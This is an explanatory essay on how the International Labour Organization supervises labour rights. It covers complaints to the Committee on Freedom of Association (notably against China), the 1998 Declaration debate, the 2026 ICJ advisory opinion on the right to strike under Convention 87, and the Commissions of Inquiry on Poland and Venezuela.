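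The ILO's *Compendium of rules applicable to the Governing Body* (2021) sets out the legal argument for reviewing states that have not ratified. The Constitution makes freedom of association one of the organisation's aims, and a state accepts the Constitution when it joins. How the state treats its unions is therefore no longer a purely domestic matter, and the ILO can examine it without interfering in the state's internal affairs. The Compendium also cites the Commission's 1975 report on Chile, which described the principles of freedom of association as "customary rules above the Conventions". Customary rules bind states through general practice, without a treaty.

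The ILO Constitution names freedom of association without defining it, which weakens the case for reviewing states that have not ratified. The Committee on Freedom of Association takes the details from the principles in the relevant conventions, chiefly Nos. 87 and 98, so it holds these states to much the same rules that they declined to accept. The defence is that governments agreed to this. Helfer (2007), in *Monitoring Compliance with Un-Ratified Treaties*, treats such monitoring as authority that states have granted to an international organisation, and the Governing Body, where governments hold half the seats, has repeatedly approved the committee's mandate. The committee can also only make recommendations, and without ratification a case can't go on to a Commission of Inquiry or Article 33. Governments have answered the committee's letters for seventy years, which probably supports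 its authority better than the claim that freedom of association is a customary rule.

### From a letter to a report

A national union or employers' organisation with a direct interest can complain, as can another government or an international body with consultative status at the ILO, such as the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC). Other international federations can complain when the matter affects their members. Employers use the procedure too. The International Organisation of Employers and its Venezuelan affiliate brought a case against Venezuela that has been open for two decades. Individuals can't file, as the human rights federation FIDH points out in its guide *Complaints Regarding Freedom of Association*, so a worker needs an organisation willing to act for her.

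The Committee on Freedom of Association decides for itself what counts as a union. It accepts complaints from organisations that the government has dissolved or refused to register, and from leaders who have fled abroad. Otherwise a government could end a case by dissolving the union that brought it. For the same reason, when a union withdraws its complaint, the committee checks whether the government put pressure on it before deciding whether to close the case.

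The complaint must be in writing, signed and backed by evidence of specific violations. The complainant has a month to add to it. The complainant doesn't have to go through the national courts first, although the committee may wait for a court ruling that would help it decide the case. The Office then asks the government for a reply. If none comes, the committee sends an urgent appeal, warning that it may decide the case at its next meeting without the reply.

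The committee has an independent chair and three members and three deputies from each group. They sit in a personal capacity, meet three times a year and try to reach unanimous decisions. Members leave the room when the committee discusses a case against their own country, as the Japanese member did in 2025. Since 2021 the two sides have also been able to suspend a case for up to six months to try conciliation in the country concerned.

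The committee ends each examination on the merits with one of three kinds of report, which it sends to the Governing Body for approval. A definitive report closes the case. In a second kind, the committee makes recommendations and asks the government to keep it informed of what follows. The committee issues an interim report when it still needs information. According to the ILO's *411th Report of the Committee on Freedom of Association* (2025), the committee examined 17 cases at its May and June 2025 meeting and reached interim conclusions in 12.

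Follow-up depends on whether the state has ratified the relevant convention. If it has, the committee normally passes the case to the Committee of Experts, which can publish an observation that can lead to a public hearing. If it hasn't, the Director-General reminds the government from time to time and asks what it has done, and the committee reports on the situation. The government doesn't have to do more than reply, and some governments don't reply at all.

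The committee had 96 cases open at that meeting. Its lists identify the country in 94 of them:

| Region | Open cases, June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 62 |
| Asia, the Pacific and the Arab states | 17 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 8 |
| Africa | 7 |

Argentina alone had nine cases, more than all of Africa. These counts are a poor measure of where unions are worst off, because a case needs an organisation that knows the procedure and isn't too frightened to use it. Unions in Latin America have used it heavily. Debre and Koliev found the same bias in comments to the experts.

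### Nine years of letters to China

In late 2015, police in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong detained staff of groups that advised workers in labour disputes. Amnesty International's *China* described an apparently coordinated crackdown, with four activists in criminal detention and another four missing. The ITUC complained to the committee in February 2016 (Case 3184).

The government replied twice that year. According to China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong labour group, the committee found the replies too vague about the disputes and what the activists had done. The group's *ILO urges China to allow previously arrested labour activists to continue* (2016) records that in its first interim report, in November 2016, the committee asked for the court judgments against three activists and wanted the government to let them go on advising workers.

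The case grew after police in Shenzhen detained 30 people in July 2018, following a protest connected with the Jasic Technology factory. According to labour groups cited by Amnesty International (2018), managers had accused workers there of trying to form an illegal union. Students and recent graduates who supported the workers disappeared into custody later that year, and the ITUC added their names to the complaint.

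China's main defence is that it punished these people for crimes, not for union activity. At least in its latest replies, it doesn't rely on never having ratified the conventions. The committee's standing rule, when a government makes this defence, is to ask for the judgment so that it can see what the court convicted the person of. China answers that its criminal procedure law gives it no basis for sending judgments to international organisations. The committee has offered to accept detailed summaries and has suggested that China change the law if necessary.

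This dispute over documents has kept the case at the interim stage. Without the judgments, the committee can't establish that the convictions were for union work, and it won't accept the government's word that they weren't. The government has asked the committee to close the case. By refusing, the committee keeps the allegations on the Governing Body's agenda, which is about the only pressure it can apply.

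By June 2025 China's government had told the committee that eight people detained in 2018 were free. The committee still had no detailed reply about 23 other activists and supporters, many of whom the ITUC listed as missing or unreachable. It repeated its request for a visit by an ILO representative, which requires China's consent.

A release that follows a request from the committee may have another cause, as it probably did in the case of the labour activist Wang Jianbing. Police arrested him in September 2021, together with Huang Xueqin, a women's rights activist (the ILO spells her name Hiang). In October 2023 the committee urged China to free Wang immediately, but in June 2024 a court sentenced him to three and a half years for inciting subversion, and Huang to five. In April 2025 the government reported that Wang had been released. The committee found this hard to reconcile with his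 sentence and asked for confirmation. But three and a half years from the date of his arrest ended in March 2025, so he most likely served his full term.

The ITUC said in October 2024 that China had shown no intention of amending its Trade Union Law. Police also went on arresting labour activists after the committee's first report. Such detentions predated 2016. The ILO's Case No. 2189, which began with a complaint in 2002, included the detention of a man in Shanxi who had tried to set up a federation for retired workers. The procedure did produce information about some detainees and a public list of those the government had not accounted for, but the publicity gave China little reason to accept unions outside the Communist Party's control.

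Democracies can also ignore the committee. In 2009 American transit workers complained to it about New York's Taylor Law, which bans strikes by public employees and penalises unions that break the ban. The committee upheld their complaint, according to the Transport Workers Union (2011), but New York kept the ban.

At its June 2025 meeting, the committee closed seven of the eight older cases whose follow-up it reviewed. A closed case doesn't prove that the government complied, because the committee also closes cases when it has nothing further to ask.

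### The 1998 Declaration

The committee covers only union rights. For other subjects, the ILO has long relied on reports that non-ratifying states must submit when the Governing Body asks. Each year the experts use these reports and comments from unions and employers to write a General Survey of law and practice on one theme, but the survey doesn't decide complaints.

On 18 June 1998 the Conference went further. It declared that all members, because they are members, must respect, promote and realise in good faith the principles behind the fundamental conventions. There were four: the freedom of workers and employers to organise and bargain collectively, and an end to forced labour, to child labour and to discrimination in jobs.

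In June 2022 the Conference added a safe and healthy working environment to the ILO's fundamental principles and rights at work. Conventions 155 and 187 became fundamental at the same time, although fewer than half the members had ratified either. The principle therefore covered many states that had never accepted the conventions' detailed rules.

Under the Declaration's follow-up, a state that has not ratified a fundamental convention reports every year on any changes in its law and practice, and unions and employers can comment. The annex describes the aim as strictly promotional, so the reports are meant to show where a country needs help and are not used to declare a breach. The Declaration also warns members not to use labour standards for protectionist trade purposes. This reassured developing countries, which feared that richer ones would use these standards to justify trade barriers.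 No delegate voted against the Declaration, though 43 abstained.

### Did principles replace conventions?

In *'Core Labour Standards' and the Transformation of the International Labour Rights Regime* (2004), the international human rights lawyer Philip Alston argued that the Declaration's approach relied too heavily on principles. A convention has articles that experts can apply to a case. The EU's criticism of Russia, for example, rested partly on Article 5 of Convention 87, which gives unions the right to join international organisations. The phrase "freedom of association" alone doesn't settle whether they have that right, and a government, company or trade negotiator can claim to honour the principle by their own definition. Alston also thought that a promotional system would let governments off too lightly and that a list of "core" standards would push the others aside. He wanted the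 ILO to tie the principles firmly to its conventions, strengthen the follow-up and monitor the trade arrangements that cite the Declaration.

Two replies to Alston appeared in 2005. Brian Langille, a Canadian labour lawyer, argued in *Core Labour Rights: The True Story* that the list was not arbitrary, because workers who can organise and are free from coercion and discrimination can bargain for better wages and hours themselves. Langille also held that decent labour law serves a country's own interests, in which case advice and help make more sense than penalties. Francis Maupain, a former ILO legal adviser, wrote in *Revitalization Not Retreat* that Alston's thesis "lacks a clear and coherent methodological framework", and saw the Declaration as a way to extend protection to all workers. Alston answered in the same issue of the journal, in *Facing Up to the Complexities of the ILO's Core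 Labour Standards Agenda*.

Ratifications rose after the 1998 Declaration, which suggests that governments did not treat it as an easy substitute for ratifying. Convention 87 had about 120 ratifications in 1998 and has nearly 160 now. Convention 138, on the minimum working age, went from roughly 60 to more than 170. Every member has ratified Convention 182, on the worst forms of child labour, which the Conference adopted in 1999. Supervision has also continued, and the experts still publish hundreds of observations a year. On substitution, Maupain's argument is stronger. The figures don't show that the Declaration caused the rise, because the ILO had already begun a ratification campaign in 1995 and some governments had trade reasons to ratify.

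Later evidence gives more support to Alston's worry about the other standards. Most members have ratified the core conventions, but far fewer have ratified the rest, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. States also report more often on the core conventions, which took up most of the hearings in 2026. Some of this imbalance would have happened anyway, since union rights dominated the system long before 1998.

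The ratification record poses a problem for Langille's argument. Convention 87 has the fewest ratifications of the eight conventions that were fundamental before 2022, yet it protects freedom of association, the right that is supposed to let workers win the others. China ratified the two forced labour conventions in 2022 but has still not ratified Convention 87. A law that benefits a country can still harm the people who run it. Persuasion seems to work best where no government wants to defend the practice openly, as with the worst forms of child labour, and least well where the reform would create an independent rival to the government.

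The principles are less open to interpretation than Alston feared, at least for union rights, because the committee has built up decades of decisions that others can use. The EU's 2011 trade agreement with South Korea repeated the Declaration's commitment to freedom of association. In January 2021 a panel under that agreement drew on the committee's decisions and found parts of Korean union law inconsistent with the commitment. Korea ratified Conventions 87 and 98 that April, although its government had promised to do so before the panel ruled. This fits Menashe's argument that ILO standards limit how outside bodies can design their own rules.

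Others who invoke the Declaration are less bound by the ILO's reading of it. *Guangdong Authorities Arrest Labor Rights Advocates*, from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, cites the Declaration against China over the 2015 detentions. The US Congress created the commission, and the United States has not ratified the union conventions either. A government can invoke the principles abroad without accepting the experts' supervision at home, which is close to what Alston had in mind. However, Bueno and Landau (2025), in *Enforcing Workers Rights in International Law*, still locate the universal core of workers' rights in the fundamental conventions and UN human rights treaties.

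The larger gap is in who can start a case. Ma (2025) argues that ILO monitoring is more likely to bring deeper compliance when third parties can take part, because the ILO can then check what governments report about themselves. The Committee on Freedom of Association depends entirely on third parties, while the 1998 follow-up only lets them comment. No similar committee exists for the other four principles. A union in a country that has ratified neither safety convention can comment on the government's annual report, but it can't bring a case over a factory fire unless the government also violated union rights.

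## Does Convention 87 protect the right to strike, and who decides?

The text of Convention 87 does not mention a right to strike, but the Committee on Freedom of Association applied one when it upheld the New York transit workers' complaint about a strike ban. Delegates adopted the convention in 1948, and over about forty years ILO committees came to hold that it protects strikes. The employers' group began to dispute this in 1989, and in 2012 the disagreement stopped the Conference Committee from hearing any country cases. On 21 May 2026, the International Court of Justice (ICJ, or World Court) held that the convention does protect the right, with ten of the 14 sitting judges in agreement.

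### How the committees found a right to strike

The committees relied mainly on two articles. Article 3 entitles unions and employers' organisations to organise their activities and formulate their programmes. Article 10 defines such an organisation as one for "furthering and defending" the interests of workers or employers. The committees interpret a strike as an activity through which a union defends its members. They reached this position slowly, as the International Court of Justice describes in its advisory opinion *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026).

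| Year | Body | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Committee on Freedom of Association | Striking is an essential part of trade union rights (no view on Convention 87) |
| 1959 | Committee of Experts | A strike ban might conflict with Convention 87 |
| 1971 | Commission of Inquiry on Greece | Convention 87 protects the right |
| 1973 | Committee of Experts | A general ban considerably restricts what unions can do under Articles 3 and 10 |
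| 1977 | Committee on Freedom of Association | The right is linked to Article 3 |
| 1992 | Committee of Experts | The right to organise activities "includes recourse to strikes" |

Four later Commissions of Inquiry, the most recent on Myanmar in 2023, agreed with the 1971 one. The experts also worked out detailed rules, such as which public servants a state may bar from striking and when it may require a minimum service.

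The employers argued that the convention did not cover strikes and that the experts had no authority to decide the matter. The second objection had some support in the ILO's own texts. The ILO Constitution does not list the Committee of Experts among the organisation's organs, and its Article 37 sends disputes about the meaning of a convention to the ICJ. The Conference of 1926 had also denied the experts any judicial role. Workers' delegates defended both the experts' reading of the convention and their authority to make it.

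Employers had helped develop the position they were attacking. The Committee on Freedom of Association has employer members, though they sit in a personal capacity, and from 1977 it linked the right to strike to Article 3 of the convention in its decisions.

### The 2012 breakdown and the truce

In 2012 the experts published a General Survey of the fundamental conventions, which discussed strikes at length. Employers called the experts' comments on strikes illegitimate and refused to discuss cases about Convention 87 or a right to strike. The workers strongly disagreed. Because the two groups never accepted a common list of cases, the Conference Committee examined no violations of any kind that year.

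In 2013 the employers asked the experts to state in their reports that the ILO's tripartite bodies had not approved the experts' views and that the views did not bind governments. The employers argued that the ILO Constitution gave the power to interpret conventions to the ICJ.

Employers and workers reached a truce at a tripartite meeting in February 2015, issuing a joint statement that recognised a right to take industrial action but did not base it on Convention 87. The governments on the Governing Body went further in their own statement. They accepted that freedom of association "cannot be fully realized" without protection for a right to strike, but added that the right is not absolute and that national law regulates its scope.

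This allowed the hearings to continue, but since 2012 the Conference Committee has omitted the right to strike from its conclusions on Convention 87 cases. The experts could still criticise a strike ban in an observation, and delegates could still argue about it at the hearing.

### The vote to go to The Hague

Article 37 provides that any question about the meaning of a convention "shall be referred for decision" to the Court. But the ILO had referred such a question only once before, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Court of Justice*. That was in 1932, when the ICJ's predecessor advised on whether a ban on night work for women covered women in supervisory posts.

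The workers' leader on the Governing Body formally requested a referral on 12 July 2023 (ILO, *Introductory Note* to the Court, 2023). Thirty-six governments also asked for one, according to an ILO paper for the Governing Body (2023). In their letter, the workers asked whether Convention 87 protects the right to strike, and whether the experts were competent to find that right in the convention and to specify its limits. The question about the experts was removed from the Governing Body's draft before the vote.

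On 10 November 2023 the Governing Body adopted the shorter version by 33 votes to 21, according to *O direito de greve*, from the Brazilian foreign policy institute CEBRI. Given their public positions, all 14 worker members probably voted for it and all 14 employer members against, which would mean governments supported it by 19 to 7.

In *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue*, the International Organisation of Employers explained the employers' opposition. They accepted that a right to strike exists, but wanted the Conference to settle its scope by adopting a new standard. Ten years earlier they had insisted that only the Court could interpret conventions, yet now they were voting against asking it to do so. Their interests explain the change better than their legal argument does. At the Conference employers have a quarter of the votes and help draft the standards, whereas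 before the Court they were two organisations among some thirty participants.

### What the Court decided, step by step

Unusually, the Court allowed employers' and workers' organisations to take part alongside states. It held hearings from 6 to 8 October 2025. The United Kingdom and the United States withdrew written statements they had filed under previous governments, though the United Kingdom still sent lawyers to the hearings.

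All 14 judges agreed that the Court had jurisdiction. In 1946 the UN General Assembly authorised the ILO to ask the Court for opinions on legal questions within its field, and the meaning of an ILO convention is such a question. One participant argued that the Court should decline anyway, because an answer would decide a dispute between employers and workers without their consent and put the ILO's bargaining at risk. The judges replied that the two sides had already tried for years to settle the dispute, and that Article 37 did not oblige them to try anything else first.

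Some participants wanted a wider ruling on the limits of the right and on who sets them. The Court refused because the Governing Body had deliberately removed that subject.

The Court interpreted Convention 87 using the customary rules set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 31, a court starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. It also considers later practice that shows the parties agree on a meaning, and other relevant rules of international law. Under Article 32, a court may use "supplementary means", such as drafting records, to confirm its reading, or to settle the meaning if that reading is ambiguous or absurd.

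Employers' organisations wanted to limit "activities" in Convention 87 to internal matters such as adopting rules and electing officers, according to JURIST's *UN court affirms international labor treaty protects workers right to strike* (2026). The Court read the word more broadly, as generally meaning any action taken to pursue an objective, which can include a strike.

**Context and purpose.** Article 8 of the convention requires unions to respect the law of the land, and Article 9 lets each state decide how far the guarantees apply to soldiers and police. Neither limit excludes strikes. The convention aims to guarantee freedom of association as a way of improving working conditions, and striking is one of the main ways unions improve them. The Court concluded at this point that the convention's protection of freedom of association includes the right to strike.

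A significant majority of the ratifying states had accepted the committees' view in their later practice, but others had objected over the years, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland opposed it in the proceedings. The Court held that, because of this opposition, it could not find that the parties agreed. It also held that statements by supervisory committees are not in themselves the practice of states.

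The Court also considered the two UN human rights covenants of 1966. The covenant on economic and social rights expressly protects the right to strike. The covenant on civil and political rights protects freedom of association, and for over 25 years the committee that monitors it has taken this to include strikes. All but four of the states that have ratified Convention 87 have joined at least one of the covenants. The exceptions are the Comoros, Cuba, Kiribati and Saint Lucia. The Court found signs that the first three accept a right to strike, while Saint Lucia had merely never objected. From this the judges inferred a "common understanding" among the parties to Convention 87.

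The Court also looked at supplementary means of interpretation. It considered the drafting record inconclusive, but found support in the practice of most states, in regional human rights treaties and the rulings of the bodies that apply them, and in the ILO committees' own statements. It said it could give those statements "great weight", a phrase it had used about the UN's Human Rights Committee in a 2010 judgment between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Unlike that committee, some of the ILO's committees include governments, employers and workers, but the Court thought that the ILO's committees did a similar job. It added that it was not obliged to follow them.

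The opinion leaves the content, scope and conditions of the right undecided. A government therefore can't treat strikes as outside Convention 87, but the Court has not said how much notice it may require from a union or which services it may keep running during a strike.

The Court also did not rule on its opinion's legal force within the ILO. Advisory opinions don't normally bind anyone, but the words "for decision" in Article 37 are a good argument that the ILO has to treat this one as settling the question.

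### The case against the reasoning

Judges Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham, Xue Hanqin and Mahmoud Hmoud voted against the main conclusion. Tomka argued that the convention protects the "formation, autonomy and internal administration" of organisations (UN Geneva, 2026), and that the majority had extended it beyond what states agreed to.

His best evidence is the drafting record. In 1947 the American Federation of Labor proposed that the ILO consider how far states protected the right to strike, but the UN's request to the ILO left the point out. The Office then asked governments a narrower question, whether letting public officials form unions should leave open the question of their right to strike. Most answered yes. Norway wanted the two subjects kept strictly apart, and the Netherlands thought the convention should not deal with strikes at all. In its summary the Office wrote that several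 governments had stressed, "justifiably it would appear", that the proposed convention did not relate to the right to strike. It expected the Conference to take up strikes with a separate agenda item on conciliation and arbitration.

The majority answered that nearly all of this concerned public officials, so the drafters had left the general question open. That fairly describes the governments' replies, but the Office's remark was more general, and calling it "inconclusive" seems generous.

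Whether the drafting record matters depends on how clear the text is. If "activities" plainly includes strikes, the record cannot overturn that reading under Article 32. If the word is ambiguous, the record can decide its meaning, and the record favours the employers. The Court found no ambiguity, although it had said only that strikes were "capable of" falling within the word itself and had relied on the convention's purpose to go further. Vice-President Julia Sebutinde thought the text was so clear that the Court did not need to consult the drafting record. Julia Emtseva, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (2026), sees some value in the Court having done so, because the employers could see that the judges had examined their main evidence. She also warns that other courts may copy the method, settling on a reading first and then finding any conflicting record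 inconclusive.

Academics criticized the Court's use of the two covenants most. Tomka and Hmoud held that only rules binding on all parties to a treaty should count in interpreting it, since otherwise a court can indirectly bind states to things they never accepted. *ICJ's 'Right to Strike' Advisory Opinion*, in the Indian legal magazine The Leaflet, makes a similar complaint about consent. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, agrees with the outcome, arguing that freedom of association would be illusory without strikes, but thinks the Court owed states stronger reasons.

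The opinion is also in tension with itself, because the Court treated a few states' objections as enough to rule out agreement on later practice, then a few paragraphs later found a common understanding that included those same states. It noted that Costa Rica and Switzerland had accepted the covenant's right to strike without reservation. But a government can accept a duty under one treaty and deny that another contains it. Switzerland might be willing to answer to a UN committee about strikes but object to answering to the ILO.

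Julius Nippert and Simon Geiersbach partly defend the Court in Völkerrechtsblog's *(Un)Common Understandings* (2026). They argue that silence can amount to acceptance when circumstances call for a response, and that Saint Lucia had decades to object. But they fault the Court for never explaining when silence counts as acceptance. Judge Georg Nolte, who voted with the majority, would have used the covenants only as supplementary means of interpretation, an approach that depends less on state consent and leads to the same answer.

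The Court had already reached its conclusion from the Convention's text and purpose, so removing the covenants would weaken the opinion but not overturn it. The simplest argument for the result, and the one critics have most trouble answering, is that a union that can meet, elect officers and draft demands, but can never stop work, has little to bargain with. As Judge Sarah Cleveland wrote in her declaration, "Workers do not form organizations to play cards." In *Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards* (2026), the British labour lawyers Novitz and Hendy were surprised only that the vote was not unanimous.

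### Since the opinion

The day after the ICJ issued its opinion, the Canadian Labour Congress' *Canada's unions helped secure a historic ICJ ruling* (2026) cited it in a warning against weakening the Canada Labour Code. Less than three weeks later, the EU urged Russia at the Conference Committee to let railway workers strike. The opinion may also have some influence in India, which has not ratified Convention 87, because Indian courts often refer to international labour standards.

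The British government's position has been less settled. Novitz and Hendy criticise both Rishi Sunak's Conservative government and Keir Starmer's Labour government for their approach to the right to strike and the ILO's committees.

The argument has moved to the scope of the right. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) calls the opinion a turning point but probably not the end of the dispute, and counts 131 countries that restricted or banned strikes in 2025. These restrictions do not necessarily breach the convention, which allows bans on strikes by police officers and may allow many other limits, but the Court has not said which. Emtseva expects employers to keep contesting the matter because their main objection was always to who defines the right. Another contributor to Völkerrechtsblog fears that protection will be uneven because national courts, parliaments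 and international committees will each decide the details.

Mirage News' *ILO to refer dispute over right to strike* (2023) reported that the Governing Body had undertaken that year to consider follow-up once it had the Court's opinion. On the day the Court delivered its opinion, the ILO announced that the Governing Body would take the matter up at its 358th session in November 2026, according to Third World Network. One option is the employers' proposal for a new standard, which would give all three groups a say in the limits, though governments could decline to ratify it. Leaving the limits to the experts would be quicker but would not resolve the objection that started the dispute. The Governing Body could also send narrower questions to the Court, or use a clause of Article 37 that allows it to set up a tribunal to rule quickly on interpretation. As of its 2023 vote, it had never set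 up such a tribunal.

### Interpreting without a written power

The experts' lack of a written power to interpret conventions did them little visible harm for thirty years after their cautious remark of 1959. They developed rules on strikes, and some governments changed their laws in response, as Kiribati did after a request in 2022. But the experts' authority depended on others being willing to act on what they wrote. Once the employers were no longer willing, they could block the hearings that gave the experts' comments much of their public force. They could also attack the experts' mandate without having to defend any particular strike ban.

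Defining the experts' powers in 1926 might not have prevented this dispute. Members wanted the experts to have little authority then, so an express clause would probably have forbidden what the experts went on to do. The later terms of reference were vague enough to allow it.

The Constitution provided a way to settle such disputes, but 34 years passed between the employers' first challenge and the referral. Either group risked losing at the Court, and a group that could already block conclusions had little reason to take that risk. A rule that sent disputes to the Court automatically, after a set number of years or at one group's request, would have changed these incentives.

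The Court's decision to give the experts' views "great weight" now strengthens their position. Tomka objected that the majority had in effect answered the question the Governing Body removed, and he has a point, since any lawyer defending the experts will quote the phrase. Judge Dalveer Bhandari, who was in the majority, would have preferred "due weight", judged case by case, because the ILO's committees lack the quasi-judicial standing of the human rights bodies for which the Court coined "great weight". Formally, though, the Court described how it would treat the committees' views in its own reasoning. It did not oblige governments to follow them, and an employers' group that rejects the experts' rules on minimum service in the railways, for example, can still keep those rules out of the Conference Committee's conclusions.

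## What can a formal complaint and a Commission of Inquiry achieve?

Employers and workers can each keep a point out of the Conference Committee's conclusions by refusing to agree to it. Neither group can block the findings of a Commission of Inquiry this way. But the Governing Body decides whether to appoint a Commission, and it usually does not appoint one.

### Representations and complaints

An employers' or workers' organisation can make an Article 24 representation even about a country other than its own. The Governing Body first decides whether the claim is "receivable", meaning it meets formal conditions, such as that the state has ratified the convention concerned. Three Governing Body members then normally study the written evidence, but claims about union rights usually go to the Committee on Freedom of Association instead. According to Nunes Chaib, since 2004 an organisation that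 repeats an earlier claim has had to wait until the experts have checked what the government did about the last one.

FIDH's *Representations regarding violations of ILO conventions* warns that representations can take several years without producing anything campaigners can use in the meantime. It adds that people see them as less political and easier to obtain than a Commission of Inquiry. FIDH's *Comparing the ILO Mechanisms* counts 252 representations and 14 Commissions.

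An organisation can't file an Article 26 complaint in its own name, so unions and employers usually act through Conference delegates, who have filed most of the complaints. For example, 13 worker delegates filed a complaint about Zimbabwe during the 2008 Conference, according to FIDH's *Complaints Under Article 26 Regarding Violations of ILO Conventions*.

The Governing Body's officers check that the convention is in force for the state and that the complainants were accredited delegates. The Governing Body may not debate the merits at this stage. It can ask the government for comments, propose a mission, postpone its decision, close the case or appoint a Commission. The accused government may take part in these discussions even if it has no seat on the Governing Body. The other supervisory committees can keep examining the same issues until a Commission takes over.

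The Governing Body can also turn a representation into a complaint. It did this in the 1980s, after a union federation objected that West Germany was excluding communists and others the state considered extremists from public jobs.

### Gathering evidence, with or without the government

The Commission on Venezuela consisted of a judge from the Dominican Republic, a former president of Spain's Constitutional Court and a former Uruguayan labour minister. According to its report, the ILO's *Por la reconciliación nacional y la justicia social en la República Bolivariana* (2019), they received more than 200 written submissions, interviewed people by video link and visited Caracas and other cities. They also held hearings in Geneva, where the government and the complainants appeared, and officials and other witnesses testified.

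Venezuela let the Commission in, but a government can refuse, because the ILO Constitution gives a Commission no right of entry. A Commission that can't visit can still study laws and court judgments, write to other governments and question people who have left. The 1998 Commission on Myanmar interviewed refugees in neighbouring countries. The Commission on Poland, which first met in October 1983, asked eleven governments for information, six of them in Eastern Europe.

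Exiles who testify may have left long ago or have reasons to exaggerate, and no official is there to contradict them. But the government could have sent its own witnesses to Geneva, and its absence weakens any later claim that the findings are one-sided.

### The fifteen Commissions

The ILO had established 15 Commissions of Inquiry by March 2025.

| State | Year of report | Conventions examined |
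|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1962 | 105 (forced labour) |
| Liberia | 1963 | 29 (forced labour) |
| Greece | 1971 | 87, 98 (union rights) |
| Chile | 1975 | 1 (working hours), 111 (discrimination) |
| Dominican Republic and Haiti | 1983 | 29, 105, 87, 98, 95 (wages) |
| Poland | 1984 | 87, 98 |
| West Germany | 1987 | 111 |
| Nicaragua | 1991 | 87, 98, 144 (consultation with employers and unions) |
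| Romania | 1991 | 111 |
| Myanmar | 1998 | 29 |
| Belarus | 2004 | 87, 98 |
| Zimbabwe | 2009 | 87, 98 |
| Venezuela | 2019 | 26 (minimum wages), 87, 144 |
| Myanmar | 2023 | 29, 87 |
| Nicaragua | Set up in 2025 | 87, 98, 111, 144 |

Governments started only the first two cases. Ghana complained about forced labour in Portugal's African colonies, and Portugal then complained about Liberia. The ILO's *Complaint by the Government of Portugal* (1963) shows that the Liberian case depended partly on old laws that were still in force. Both accused governments changed their labour laws during the inquiries.

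In later cases, a country's conduct often changed only after its government was replaced. The Greek military regime collapsed in 1974, three years after the Commission reported. Romanians overthrew Nicolae Ceaușescu in December 1989, before the Commission on Romania had finished, and Nicaraguan voters removed the Sandinista government two months later. The new governments had their own reasons to undo what their predecessors had done, so these cases are weak evidence that the findings changed anything. Where the accused rulers stayed in power, as in Belarus and Myanmar, the Conference eventually invoked Article 33.

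Tapiola (2010), in *The ILO and the impact of labor standards*, defends the system on different grounds. The ILO can't enforce its findings, but people inside a country can use what it publishes to press for change, and other governments can add pressure from outside. On this view, a Commission can be useful even if the accused government rejects every recommendation. Poland and Venezuela are good tests of this view because both governments had organised opponents who knew the ILO well.

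### Poland: a condemned government threatens to leave

Solidarity, Poland's independent trade union, grew out of the strikes of August 1980. The agreement that ended the strike at the Gdańsk shipyard cited ILO Convention 87, which Poland had ratified in 1957, as a basis for unions free of Communist Party control.

On 13 December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski declared martial law in Poland. The authorities suspended Solidarity and interned thousands of people. In June 1982 worker delegates from France and Norway filed a complaint under Article 26, and in October the Polish parliament passed a law dissolving all existing unions. A year after the complaint, with the ILO planning an inquiry, Poland boycotted the Conference and threatened to leave the organization. The Christian Science Monitor's *Poles boycott meeting of UN labor organization* (1983) reported that Poland accused the ILO of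 interfering in its domestic affairs.

Poland refused to let the Commission in. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* records that the Commission based its report on evidence collected in the West and concluded that Poland had infringed workers' rights by suppressing Solidarity. On 16 November 1984 the Governing Body "took note" of the report, one of the mildest responses available to it. The next day Poland gave notice that it was leaving the ILO and indicated that it would return only if the organisation declared the report invalid.

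Withdrawal takes effect two years after notice, so Poland remained a member until at least November 1986. It then extended the deadline and in 1987 cancelled its withdrawal, without getting the report annulled. Its demand for annulment suggests that the findings did some damage, since a government indifferent to them would have had little reason to ask. But Poland had more at stake than its standing with the ILO, because it was deep in debt to Western lenders and wanted better relations with their governments.

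Amnesties in 1984 and 1986 freed political prisoners, but independent union activity remained illegal until April 1989. That month, after talks between the government and the opposition, parliament amended the union law and a court registered Solidarity again.

The timing of the Polish government's concessions on union pluralism points mainly to domestic causes, and neither these nor the foreign influences depended on the Commission. Poland's economy was in crisis, and two waves of strikes in 1988 convinced the leadership that it needed Solidarity's cooperation. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had made Soviet intervention less likely. The United States had imposed sanctions over martial law and lifted the last of them in 1987, before the government made any of these concessions.

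Lech Wałęsa, Solidarity's leader, nevertheless credited the Commission with a significant part in the changes that brought democracy to Poland. The ILO had supported him, which may have made him generous, but he was also well placed to judge. The government maintained that it had lawfully dissolved Solidarity and replaced it with new unions. After 1984, Solidarity could cite the contrary conclusion of three independent jurists, and foreign unions could cite it when refusing to treat the official unions as Solidarity's successors. The report probably helped Solidarity maintain its claim to exist, while the strikes and the economy forced the government to accept that claim.

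### Venezuela: employers complain, and unions join the case

The Venezuelan government's quarrel with Fedecámaras, the country's main employers' federation, goes back to April 2002, when the federation's president briefly took power in a coup. On 13 June 2015, 33 employer delegates filed a complaint alleging violence against the federation's leaders and headquarters, detentions, land seizures and a refusal to consult the federation. They said the government had not once in 16 years held a proper meeting with Fedecámaras about the minimum wage.

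The ILO had largely exhausted its ordinary procedures. By 2015 the experts had published 22 observations on how Venezuela applied Convention 87, and the Conference Committee had discussed the case 14 times. An earlier Article 26 complaint, filed in 2004, had led to a mission, which reached Venezuela ten years later, but not to a Commission of Inquiry.

The Governing Body postponed its decision on the new complaint four times, making a request each time. Some requests got a response. Shortly before the March 2017 session, for instance, the ministry met Fedecámaras twice. But the ministry never set up the permanent round table that the Governing Body wanted, so the deadlines led to meetings without changing how the government dealt with the federation. The Governing Body appointed a Commission in March 2018, after a dispute over the agenda had prevented another mission.

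The Commission took evidence from unions as well as employers. It described a web of institutions and practices that harassed Fedecámaras and any union not aligned with the government. Its recommendations included:

- an end to violence, threats and the trial of civilians in military courts
- the release of anyone jailed for legitimate union or employer activity, naming Rubén González and Rodney Álvarez
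- union registration as a formality, without official control of union elections
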